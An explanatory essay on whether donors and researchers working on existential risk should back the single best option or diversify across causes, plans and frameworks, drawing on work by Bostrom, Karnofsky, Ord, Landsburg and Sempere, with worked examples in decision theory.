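# One framework or many for reducing existential risk: the case for pluralism among theories of change, and its critics

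## What it means to diversify efforts against existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Much of the concern is about technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. A small field of researchers, charities and donors tries to make such disasters less likely, but its members disagree about how to divide their effort. Some want money and careers to go to whichever option looks best. Others, the pluralists, support several causes, plans or ways of thinking at once, even where these conflict. People on both sides use the same words for different things, so the disagreement is hard to follow without some definitions.

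### What counts as an existential risk

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves sorts definitions of the term by whether they rest on extinction, lost value or lost potential. Even the definition based on extinction, which seems the simplest, needs qualifying. Humanity will die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe, so the definition must refer to early extinction. The end of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a disaster if humans evolve into another intelligent, feeling species.

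Researchers also use broader definitions, which differ more from one another. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox apply the term to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe commonly associated with either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth early, or drastically and for ever destroy its potential to develop in desirable ways.

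If a nuclear war brought down every industrial state and the survivors rebuilt over a thousand years, it would be an existential catastrophe under the extinction-or-collapse definition. It would not be one under Bostrom's, because humanity's potential would survive; the only collapses on his list are those that keep recurring or from which humanity never recovers. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in another chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, point out that Bostrom's definition does cover a world in which nothing collapses and people live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without any major new technology. He treats it as a permanent failure if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

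A worldwide dictatorship that lasts for ever is a harder case. People survive and the state functions, so it is doubtful that the extinction-or-collapse definition covers it, but it clearly qualifies under Bostrom's. Greaves considers a similar regime that has a 1 per cent chance of falling. If "potential" means the best future still possible, humanity has lost none of it, because that future could still follow the regime's fall. She concludes that "potential" is best read as an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

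These differences affect what donors fund. A donor who cares only about permanent losses will fund whatever helps survivors recover, and may rank a recoverable collapse far below a lasting dictatorship. A donor who counts collapse itself as an existential catastrophe will spend more on preventing a war that could cause it. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics, some views that prioritize reducing suffering, and concern about the harm humans do to other animals all cast doubt on the underlying ethical premise that early extinction would be so bad.

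### Theories of change

People can share a definition and still disagree about which actions help. A theory of change sets out how someone expects an action to lead to a goal, including the steps between them and the assumptions each step depends on. The World Health Organization's *How to develop an evidence-informed theory of change for health* (2024) describes the usual chain as running from inputs, such as money and staff, through activities, immediate outputs and outcomes to long-term impact. UK Aid Connect's *Developing a Theory of Change*, guidance from a British government aid programme, also treats the evidence for each assumption as part of the theory, since the strength of that evidence may vary from link to link.

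A pandemic early-warning system is one example. Laboratories use metagenomic sequencing to read all the genetic material in a sewage sample, hoping to notice a new pathogen before hospitals do.

| Step | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| Laboratories collect and sequence sewage | The pathogen reaches the sewers in detectable amounts while few people have it |
| Analysts interpret the sequence | They can tell a new threat from contamination or a harmless source |
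| Officials decide what to do | Someone has the authority to act and knows what level of evidence should trigger action |
| Health services respond | Measures taken early work much better than the same measures taken late |
| The world avoids an existential catastrophe | The outbreaks that the system stops include some that would otherwise have caused extinction or collapse |

The evidence for these assumptions is uneven. The one about early response is well supported. The National Academies' *Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2023) explains that health authorities can control a disease far more effectively while its spread is limited. Detection is harder for the pathogens that matter most here. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) aims to catch pathogens that could infect many people without being detected by existing surveillance, for instance because symptoms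 take a long time to appear. It has mostly sampled sewage, but its researchers have compared other methods because unknown pathogens are hard to find that way.

The middle of the chain has already caused problems. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a contractor sequencing US municipal sewage reported fragments of the virus that causes COVID-19 together with apparently synthetic elements, and could not rule out something malicious. The report reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and did not explain how the contractor had collected the samples. Experts took several days to establish that the sequence was a laboratory contaminant. A year earlier, signals of H5N1 bird flu in sewage had set off expensive investigations,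 which eventually traced them to milk-processing plants and the washing of farm vehicles. BioWatch, an older US detection programme, has drawn criticism for more than two decades, partly because state and local officials lost trust in it after its false alarms.

Results were better where planners built the later steps alongside the technology. PulseNet, the US network that tracks foodborne disease, adopted whole-genome sequencing together with standard methods, shared data systems and trained local staff. The Center for Health Security credits that approach with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses and saving $500 million annually. But nobody can check the last row of the table against a similar record, because no pandemic has yet brought down global civilisation.

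A chain of assumptions is also less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of the five had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Better sequencing machines would not help an official who lacks the authority to act.

### Causes, plans and frameworks

The word "pluralism" runs together three choices that are better kept apart.

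One way to diversify is by cause. A cause area is a broad problem that donors or workers choose to address, such as pandemics, nuclear war or AI risk; many of the same donors also consider global poverty and the welfare of farm animals. The choice usually reflects a worldview, which Holden Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), defines as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs concern facts, morals and method. Two donors with the same evidence will give to different causes if one thinks that chickens matter nearly as much as humans and the other thinks that they do not matter at all.

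Someone who has chosen a cause still has to choose a plan. Early warning of pandemics, for example, competes for funds with vaccine research, protective equipment and limits on dangerous experiments. Each approach has its own theory of change, and a flaw in one theory need not appear in the others.

Efforts can also differ in their frameworks, meaning the definitions, values and methods people use to identify and compare existential risks. A researcher who estimates a probability for each separate hazard uses a different framework from one who studies how weaknesses in food or power systems might combine into a disaster. This is the main kind of variety that Futerman, Beard, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) call for in their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*.

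Someone can accept pluralism about one of these without accepting it about the others. Bostrom prioritises a single goal with his rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Yet in the same paper he suggests that the most cost-effective step today may be to fund analysis of a wide range of risks and of strategies against them. Conversely, a foundation could divide its money among poverty, animal welfare and catastrophic risks but back only one plan in each area. A historian who wants the field to accept more methods might still spend a whole career on nuclear war.

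Worldviews and frameworks overlap a little, since both contain values, but people use a worldview to decide where to give and a framework to decide what counts as an existential risk and how large it is.

### Individuals, funders and fields

How much to diversify also depends on who is choosing. *Worldview Diversification* describes how Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker co-founded by Karnofsky and formerly called Open Philanthropy, divides its resources among four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that extends moral concern to animals. The organisation thinks that smaller donors, and donors with more conviction about one worldview, may sensibly stay within a single area. This is partly because a donor with $1,000 will not use up the best opportunities in any cause, whereas a foundation with hundreds of millions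 might.

An individual choosing a career has a further reason to concentrate on one problem, because expertise takes years to build. *Doing good together*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recommends a "portfolio approach" for communities whose members share the same aims, under which individuals become more willing to specialise and the community spreads out more. Ten people who each split their week equally among ten problems would work on the same problems as ten specialists, but probably less effectively.

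Organisations can also specialise. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the non-profit 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work. Its older material on other subjects would stay online. The decision could be right for 80,000 Hours even if not every organisation should do the same.

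Nobody allocates the effort of a whole field the way a funder allocates its budget. A field's diversity results from many separate decisions, so a field can be very diverse even if everyone in it specializes. It can also be narrower than its members would like. If one foundation supplies most of the money, the field ends up with the balance that foundation considers sensible, whatever the researchers think.

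### Expected value, risk neutrality, diminishing returns and correlation

Most arguments for or against spreading effort rely on basic decision theory. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives saved.

A risk-neutral donor cares only about the expected number of lives saved, not how widely the results might vary. Such a donor would choose a grant that saves more than 90 lives on average over saving 90 for certain, even if the grant had a nine-in-ten chance of saving nobody. A donor who prefers the certain 90 is risk averse.

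Returns diminish when each additional unit of money or effort achieves less than the one before. Karnofsky's rough guess is that, for causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk that already receive tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. If $20 million achieved 100 units of good, the next $180 million would add only 100 more. He sees little such decline for cash transfers to the global poor. Where returns do fall this steeply, even a risk-neutral funder may do more good by splitting its money between causes than by spending it all on its favourite.

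Correlation is the tendency of outcomes to occur together. Suppose that two early-warning systems, one in the sewers and one at airports, each fail to bring about a response 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together 1 per cent of the time. If the failures always have the same cause, such as a single overstretched health department that receives both alarms, they fail together 10 per cent of the time and the second system adds no protection. Most real cases fall between these two. Investors and planners putting together a portfolio, a set of efforts chosen for how they perform together, therefore need to know how correlated the efforts are as well as how good each one is.

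### Where the positions part

Some people want each unit of money or effort to go where its expected value is highest, even if that means backing one cause and one plan. Supporters of worldview diversification put significant resources behind each worldview they find highly plausible. Critics such as Cremer and Kemp, who object to the dominance of what they call the techno-utopian approach, want researchers to study existential risk through a wider range of frameworks. Proponents of defence in depth want several layers of protection against the same risk, so that harm occurs only if every layer fails.

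Much of the disagreement is about whether uncertainty alone is a reason to diversify, or only when returns diminish or some other condition holds. People also disagree about whether a field with several frameworks learns more than a field with one, or just finds it harder to reach agreement. Defence in depth is less effective the more its layers tend to fail together, and some strategies in any mixture may obstruct the others. Some of these questions can be checked against the records of confident forecasters and of organisations that committed to one cause.

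## The case for backing the single best option

The simplest argument for concentration was made about charitable giving rather than existential risk. In *Giving your all* (1997), a column for the online magazine Slate, Steven Landsburg argued that small donors who care only about the people they help should give everything to one charity. Someone who gives $100 to the aid agency CARE today has judged that to be the best use of $100. It will almost certainly still be the best use tomorrow, so giving the next $100 to the American Cancer Society amounts to admitting that today's gift was a mistake.

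The economist Landsburg argues that diversifying makes sense for investments and leisure but not for charity, because of scale. A modest purchase of Microsoft shares can give a small investor all the technology stock they need, but no ordinary gift noticeably reduces child hunger. Few donors, he argues, would switch their own gift to cancer research on hearing that a friend was about to give $100 to CARE. Yet a donor's own $100 gift yesterday met as much of CARE's need as the friend's will, so it is no better a reason to switch. Landsburg suspects that people who split their gifts enjoy being able to list ten charities they have helped.

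The mathematics is short. Let x, y and z be the current budgets of three charities and U(x, y, z) the good they do between them. A donor adds small amounts a, b and c. The good done is then approximately

U(x, y, z) + a·U₁ + b·U₂ + c·U₃

where U₁ is the good that one more dollar does at the first charity, and so on. If a, b and c must add up to a fixed sum, the donor does best by putting all of it where the extra dollar does most. Uncertainty about how the charities will use the money makes no difference, because the donor can read U as expected good.

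The approximation holds only if the gift is too small to change the ranking. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good at a charity with a $50 million budget and 0.95 units at its nearest rival, and the first figure falls steadily as money comes in, reaching 0.5 if the budget doubles. A gift of $1,000 lowers it to 0.99999, and it takes $5 million to lower it to 0.95. The small donor should therefore give everything to the first charity, while a foundation with $20 million should start splitting after the first $5 million. If a thousand donors act on the same ranking at once and give $10,000 each, half of their $10 million arrives after the first charity has lost its lead, and they may not notice.

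*The one charity theorem*, an online essay on the same result, adds an exception for charities so small that modest gifts bring steeply diminishing returns. The result may still apply to whole classes of charity. A donor might reasonably support several microfinance projects but have no reason to give to other kinds of charity. The same argument applies to donated time.

### Astronomical stakes

Landsburg leaves donors to decide which option is best. Bostrom argued that for anyone who is risk neutral and judges outcomes by their total wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". His later rule of thumb, maxipok, extends this priority to anyone acting out of impersonal concern for others.

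The argument depends on how many people could live in the future. Pierson and Gibert, in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, summarise a 2021 version by Hilary Greaves and the philosopher Will MacAskill. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, it has more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth may stay habitable for billions. If a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives in expectation. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that malaria nets save a life for about $5,000, so saving 100 million people with nets would cost $500 billion, even if that many were at risk. Someone who accepts these numbers and gives future lives equal weight should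 prefer the cut in risk if it costs less than that.

Some philosophers reject any decision theory that lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine what to do. A newer objection comes from people who agree that the long-term future matters most. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, describes a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarianism would permanently make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If a flourishing future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Anyone following maxipok would still set up the government, because maxipok counts only the one-point gain in the chance of avoiding catastrophe and ignores the 5 per cent loss in the future's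 value.

Bostrom defends maxipok by arguing that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, partly because any sufficiently good civilisation may converge over time on something close to the best. If so, influencing which future follows survival achieves little. The Forethought article replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, leaving a future anywhere between terrible and excellent. That seems right, and it means that maxipok is too narrow as a sole rule. But it does not count against concentrating on one option, because a donor could put existential risk and the quality of surviving futures on one scale and still back whichever project scores highest.

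### When options differ by a factor of thousands

Karnofsky, whose organisation chose to diversify, also set out the case against doing so, using estimates from 2016. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns aimed at companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gained two years of life that was 25 per cent better, a dollar would buy the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Which is the better use of money then depends almost entirely on how much a hen matters compared with a person.

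| Value of a human year compared with a hen year | Good done per dollar by hen campaigns compared with malaria nets |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10,000 times as much |
| 10 times as great | 1,000 times as much |
| 100 times as great | 100 times as much |
| 10,000 times as great | The same |
| Hens do not matter at all | None |

Only someone whose ratio is close to 10,000 would find the two options about equally good, and there is no reason to expect the right ratio to be near that number. Karnofsky thinks something similar holds for other pairs of causes, though they are much harder to quantify. One option is probably far better than the other, so a donor who splits the money is sure to spend a good part of it badly. The donor may not know which option is better, but a large enough potential gain can outweigh that uncertainty. If one worldview seems 10,000 times as good as the rest, a 1 per cent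 chance that it is right still makes it 100 times as good in expectation.

Investors would not bet everything on a 1 per cent chance, because someone who goes bankrupt cannot invest again. Karnofsky points out that a philanthropist whose grants achieve nothing suffers no such additional penalty. Humanity can still lose everything, but a donor trying to maximise the probability of survival has already taken that loss into account.

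### Two independent risks

Suppose humanity faces two independent existential risks this century, one of 10 per cent and one of 1 per cent. Its chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891.

| Action | Chance of surviving both | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 89.1% | – |
| Halve the larger risk | 94.05% | 4.95 |
| Halve the smaller risk | 89.55% | 0.45 |
| Remove the larger risk | 99% | 9.9 |
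| Remove the smaller risk | 90% | 0.9 |

Halving the larger risk does more than five times as much good as eliminating the smaller one. If the same effort would halve either risk, it should clearly go to the larger one.

Halving a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe improves humanity's overall chance of survival eleven times as much as halving a separate 1 per cent risk, though the first risk is only ten times as large. This is because protection against one disaster helps only if humanity survives the other. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give a starker example. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4 per cent and 40 per cent, raising the first to 9 per cent does more for overall survival (3.6 per cent) than doubling the second to 80 per cent (3.2 per cent). The effect shrinks when risks are small. In an online discussion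 of the paper, Elga calculates that with survival chances of 90 and 99 per cent, a small cut to the larger risk improves overall survival only 10 per cent more than an equal cut to the smaller one. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar point in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020).

Ord also expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critics' working notes, he suggests checking a result by assuming that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated. In this example, removing the larger risk is much more valuable under all three assumptions. If the risks are fully correlated, the smaller disaster strikes only in worlds where the larger one does too, so the total risk is 10 per cent. Removing the larger disaster lowers that total by nine points, while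 removing the smaller one doesn't change it. If the two never occur together, the total is 11 per cent, and removing the larger lowers it by ten points, compared with one point for the smaller.

Spending everything on one risk still cannot bring the total below the risk left alone. If the world eliminated the 10 per cent risk and did nothing else, a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would remain. Elga and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed budget when each dollar spent on a given risk always raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. For each risk, they divide the current chance of survival by the increase per dollar. The money should go to the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio matches the next lowest, then to both together, and so on. In the example, if a dollar reduces either risk by the same amount, all the money should go to the larger risk until it has also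 fallen to 1 per cent, and the rest should be split between the two.

Elga and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. Participants (2,072 across the whole study) spread the money more evenly than was optimal. They gave more to risks that money could readily reduce, but not enough to those that humanity was least likely to survive. The finding gives some reason to distrust the intuition that an even split is prudent. It doesn't show how concentrated real budgets should be, because the researchers drew the risks at random and picked problems whose best answers ranged from an even split to funding a single risk.

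### Specialists and the world's portfolio

Concentrating funding also has practical advantages. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time member of staff on each cause, with up to three colleagues who know enough to challenge them. Staffing a cause is a fixed cost, so it takes up a larger share of a small funder's budget. If an informed grant-maker costs $200,000 a year, a foundation with an annual budget of $1 million can give away $800,000 if it works on one cause, but only $200,000 if it hires a specialist for each of four. Some projects also need a minimum amount of funding to achieve anything, so paying for half of a vaccine trial may produce no results.

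A single goal also makes it easier for donors to hold an organisation to account. If a charity exists only to persuade DNA manufacturers to screen their orders, donors can check whether it has succeeded, whereas a charity with ten goals can report on whichever went best. This helps less when the goal is a long shot with few visible milestones, because years without success look much the same whether the goal was chosen well or badly.

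A specialist can also make the world's effort more diverse. Ord starts from the portfolio that the whole world should hold. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes his principle of proportionality, which says that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, each should receive resources "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". He thinks individuals and groups should then try to move the actual portfolio closer to the ideal one, which for individuals and small groups usually means putting all their efforts into a single risk.

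The best option for one person depends on what everyone else is doing. In the two-risk example, the larger risk contributes 9.9 points and the smaller 0.9, so the ideal split is about 92 to 8. Suppose the world spends $99 million on the larger risk and $1 million on the smaller. A newcomer who works only on the smaller risk moves the world closer to that split, even though they do nothing about the larger one. If every doubling of spending removes the same share of a risk, the next dollar's effect is proportional to the size of the risk divided by what people already spend on it, so a dollar does about nine times as much good on the smaller risk.

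The principle is less well supported than the example suggests. According to the critique, Ord credits it to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose article states it only as a conjecture. The critics also doubt that the main risks are equally tractable. They think the remaining problems in biosecurity are largely matters of engineering and regulation, but that researchers do not yet understand how an AI catastrophe would unfold well enough to know what would prevent it.

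### The conditions for concentrating

A donor needs a common measure of value to call one option the best. This is easier within work on existential risk. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that researchers can compare these risks by probability alone because they assume that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. The assumption is reasonable for an asteroid and a pandemic that would each cause extinction. It is weaker for a dictatorship under which people still live tolerable lives, and it doesn't help compare a pandemic with the suffering of hens. A donor who is unsure how much a hen's suffering matters needs a rule for acting under moral uncertainty before using the table of ratios to choose the best option.

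Returns must also not fall so much over the amount the donor has to give that the leading option loses its advantage. Small donors can usually assume this, and so can large ones if the lead is big enough. Karnofsky guesses that extra dollars do, on average, a ninth as much good as the earlier ones. If so, a cause that began 100 times as good as its rival would still be about 11 times as good, but one that began only twice as good would have fallen well behind.

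The estimates also have to be reliable enough to rank the options, and the case for existential risk is weakest on this point. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, told Pierson and Gibert that he does not think existential risk is very high or that donor-funded work to reduce it achieves much. He also questions what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low once humanity gets through the present period.

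The astronomical figures depend heavily on that hypothesis. Ord puts existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If it stayed at one in six in every later century, humanity could expect to survive only five more centuries on average. Removing all the risk in this century would raise the average to six. That extra century would be valuable, but far less so than saving 10¹⁶ lives. To get the astronomical figure, a donor has to believe both that risk is high enough now to be worth reducing and that it will later become almost negligible.

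Thorstad accepts that preventing pandemics does good but questions whether it is the best use of money. He suggests that on more modest estimates, malaria prevention might do more. A donor who shares these doubts need not diversify, and could still follow Landsburg's advice by giving everything to malaria nets.

Unreliable estimates matter more when the options are close. Ord's figures are his own judgements, informed by experts, and according to the critique there is no evidence of useful forecasting more than about five years ahead. If the 10 per cent and 1 per cent in the example could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the true order might be the reverse. The same errors would not change the order if one risk were thousands of times larger than the other. But estimates that far apart are also suspect, and Karnofsky notes that a proper allowance for error would shrink his 10,000-fold difference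 by some unknown amount. Landsburg would reply that an uncertain donor still has a best guess and should act on it. But when the leading options are close and the evidence is poor, the donor may gain little by picking the right one, and the next dollar may be best spent on better estimates.

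## Spreading resources across worldviews

Better estimates cannot settle every choice between causes. A donor with more data on cage-free campaigns, for example, would still not know how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's. In 2016, Karnofsky set out the case for backing a single best guess while explaining why his own foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had decided against it. His argument for diversifying depends on the funder finding several worldviews highly plausible and expecting strongly diminishing returns from putting all its money behind any one of them.

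The first condition requires an unusual kind of doubt. Some people would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99 per cent likely to be misguided, so hardly anything could change where they give. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought that with more reflection he might decide that any of several worldviews was the best bet, even in terms of expected value, partly because he saw reasonable people who knew the arguments for each worldview and still rejected it. He therefore treated the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value, though he found this uncertainty hard to model formally.

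### The arithmetic of ten worldviews

Karnofsky imagines a funder choosing among ten worldviews, one of which looks five times as good as each of the others. Suppose one unit of money does 5 units of good under the leading worldview and 1 under any other, and spending ten times as much on one worldview only doubles the good. Spending ten units on the leading worldview then does 10 units of good, while spending one unit on each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14. Diversifying is therefore 1.4 times as good, according to a footnote in Coefficient Giving's essay.

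The funder can do better than an even split by giving more to the leading worldview. If the same rule about returns holds at every scale, spending x units of money on a worldview produces v × x^0.301 units of good, where v is the good that the first unit does and 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. The funder does best when the last dollar achieves the same amount under every worldview, which happens when each budget is proportional to v^1.43. Since 5^1.43 is 10, the leader should get ten times as much as each rival, or 10/19 of the total. This split produces about 15.7 units of good.

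| How many times as good the leader is | All on the leader | Even split | Best split | Leader's share of the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 11.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 24.5 | 75% |
| 100 | 200 | 109 | 201.7 | 99% |

Splitting money evenly across causes does more good than concentrating it on the best one until the best is nine times as good as the others. When the best cause is 100 times as good, spreading the last 1 per cent of the money over nine other causes raises the total good done by less than 1 per cent, which would hardly justify the cost of the extra staff. Karnofsky accepts that a lead of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns.

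The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If ten times the money did five times the good, a funder whose favourite was five times as good as each of the others would achieve 25 units of good by concentrating and only 14 by splitting evenly. The best split would give the favourite 96 per cent of the money.

Karnofsky also considers a funder whose estimates are partly wrong. One of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which ones. Concentrating on the apparent leader then achieves about 208 on average, while an even split achieves at least 1,008. But these errors also remove most of the leader's relative advantage, since its expected value is now 104 (a tenth of 1,000 plus four-fifths of 5), compared with 100.8 for each of the others. The options are therefore almost equally good in expectation, which is when spreading money helps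 most.

The case for spreading resources therefore depends on the assumption that any worldview could turn out to be worth far more than expected. If only the leading worldview had a one-in-ten chance of being worth 1,000, concentrating resources on it would again be better. Many people who prioritise existential risk see their position roughly this way, because they think no plausible error could make malaria nets as valuable as a future containing 10¹⁶ lives.

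### Agreements behind a veil of ignorance

In his next argument, Karnofsky treats worldviews as the outlooks of different people rather than as rival guesses about the same thing. These people's values would still differ however much they learned. He asks what they would agree to if they had to negotiate before knowing how much money each would have. This is a form of the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, though Karnofsky notes that his version differs from Rawls's.

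People who support different causes might agree in advance that anyone who ends up with far more money than the rest will give some of it to the others' most important causes, up to some point of diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten people, and one of them, chosen at random, will receive ten units of money. If the winner keeps everything, each person has a one-in-ten chance of achieving 2 units of good for their own cause, an average of 0.2. If the winner shares equally, every cause gets 1 unit of good for certain, though the winner achieves half as much for their own cause as by keeping everything. Judged by their own values, each person's prospects before the draw are five times as good if they agree to share, and nobody has to weigh animal welfare against human welfare.

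Nobody has made this agreement, and a real foundation already knows it has the money. It must also decide whose values to include in the negotiation; otherwise it would owe something to every fanatic. Karnofsky includes only worldviews he finds appealing, so the result still depends on the funder's own judgement.

The argument may also apply more widely than Karnofsky wants. People certain of their values would gain as much from the agreement as people with doubts, so a billionaire convinced that only existential risk matters would owe money to the other nine causes. Yet he says diversification does not make sense for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

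### Worldviews without a common scale

In its current explanation of the policy, Coefficient Giving says the most compelling argument is a related one, that worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning there is no obvious shared scale for measuring them. For example, treating human and animal suffering alike may seem to some people to miss what is distinctively bad about human suffering. A conversion rate between the two kinds of suffering would not resolve this disagreement, because the sides differ about what kind of thing matters.

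The hen example shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. On Karnofsky's figures, a dollar buys either 100 years of hen life through hen campaigns or a hundredth of a year of human life through malaria nets. Suppose a donor thinks a human year is equally likely to be worth one hen year or a million. Measured in human years, the campaigns come out 5,000 times as good as the nets, because hens may count equally. Measured in hen years, the nets come out 50 times as good as the campaigns, because a human year may be worth a million hen years. The donor's beliefs are the same in both calculations. This is a version of the two-envelopes problem, and learning more about hens will not settle which unit to use.

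Coefficient Giving divides money mainly according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard, and it acknowledges that the philosophical position behind the policy is controversial.

### Options and learning

A foundation that works in several areas can also change direction faster. Building expert staff and the fields they support takes years, and Karnofsky thought it very possible that in a decade some other worldview would look strongest. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives some evidence that this flexibility is valuable. The organisation began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before the launch of ChatGPT. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing, and at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his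 colleagues believed. He now sees continued fast progress in AI as the default.

By then the organisation already had a field to fund. In 2019 it had made a $250,000 grant to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A foundation that had waited until Berger was convinced would have started years later. But a foundation that had put all its money into AI in 2015 would also have had a field to fund, so the example supports keeping a stake in an uncertain cause more than it supports a broad portfolio.

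Some causes also give much faster feedback than others. Work on global catastrophic risks may produce no visible results for years, while Karnofsky chose criminal justice reform largely because progress there seemed achievable. Working on both lets a funder test some of its methods sooner.

More long shots also make a track record easier to judge. If ten independent projects each have a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten failed, that would be only weak evidence of bad judgement, since it would happen 35 per cent of the time even if the estimates were right. Karnofsky adds that the benefit is smaller still because the same people choose all the projects using similar reasoning.

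He also expected a varied staff to be useful to more donors, because people with similar values often disagree about which cause is best. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its largest funder, more than twice as much as the year before. That fits his prediction, but the organisation had also changed its name to attract other donors and enlarged the team that works with them.

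Little of this applies to individual donors, who have no teams of specialists to redeploy. Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense even for someone giving $100,000 a year.

### Fixed budgets and missed gains

In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had enough money to make every grant that looked strong by the standards of its cause, so the policy required few sacrifices. Choices between worldviews become harder when money is short. Nuño Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) identifies a problem with one obvious approach, giving each cause a fixed annual budget.

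Suppose a funder measures the good done in one cause in green units and in another in red units. In the first year, the last million dollars would buy 10 green units or 2 red ones. In the second year, the same sum would buy 4 green units or 6 red ones. The funder keeps each budget the same in both years.

In the first year, the funder spends its last red million on 2 red units when it could have bought 10 green ones, which implies that it values a red unit at least five times as much as a green one. In the second year, it gives up 6 red units for 4 green ones, which implies that it values a green unit more than a red one. If it moved the first-year money to green and the second-year money to red, it would gain 6 green units and 4 red ones overall.

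| | Green units | Red units |
|---|---|---|
| Move $1 million from red to green in year one | +10 | −2 |
| Move $1 million from green to red in year two | −4 | +6 |
| Total change | +6 | +4 |

Economists call a change that makes some things better and nothing worse a Pareto improvement. The objection is powerful because it holds even if the funder does not know how many green units a red one is worth. Incommensurability therefore does not justify fixed budgets, since the funder has lost something by the standards of both worldviews.

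Sempere acknowledges that funders cannot yet make the estimates needed to find most of these improvements. He considers estimation fairly advanced in global health, but only beginning in animal welfare and very rudimentary in speculative work on the long-term future. In the example, the funder also has to predict in the first year what red projects will be worth in the second. Sempere argues that better estimates would be worth buying, because they might cost less than $10 million and Open Philanthropy had tens of billions. That may be too optimistic for existential risk, where more research does not produce the frequent outcomes that make estimates in global health reliable.

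He also recognises that Open Philanthropy's system was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticises. He quotes Open Philanthropy as saying it would accept a modest, ordinary loss by one worldview's standards to gain an unusually large amount of good by another's. In an update on its priorities, Open Philanthropy also discussed modelling worldviews as agents that make deals, with more capital going to those that have outstanding opportunities by their own standards. Sempere finds this inelegant, and would prefer the funder to estimate how much it values results in one cause relative to another.

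### Bargains between worldviews

Such trades would remove the flaw in fixed budgets. The green budget's manager could borrow a million dollars from the red budget's manager in the first year and repay it in the second. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, describe several other bargains that managers with different worldviews might make.

Two managers can pool money on a project that neither ranks first. If returns do not diminish, a manager whose contribution the other matches gains as long as the shared project is more than half as good as their own favourite. Under Karnofsky's steeper assumption about diminishing returns, doubling the money raises the good done by only 23 per cent, so the shared project has to be at least 81 per cent as good. Pandemic prevention might meet that bar for both a donor who cares about people alive now and one who cares about the distant future.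 It is harder to think of a project that would also satisfy a donor who cares mainly about hens.

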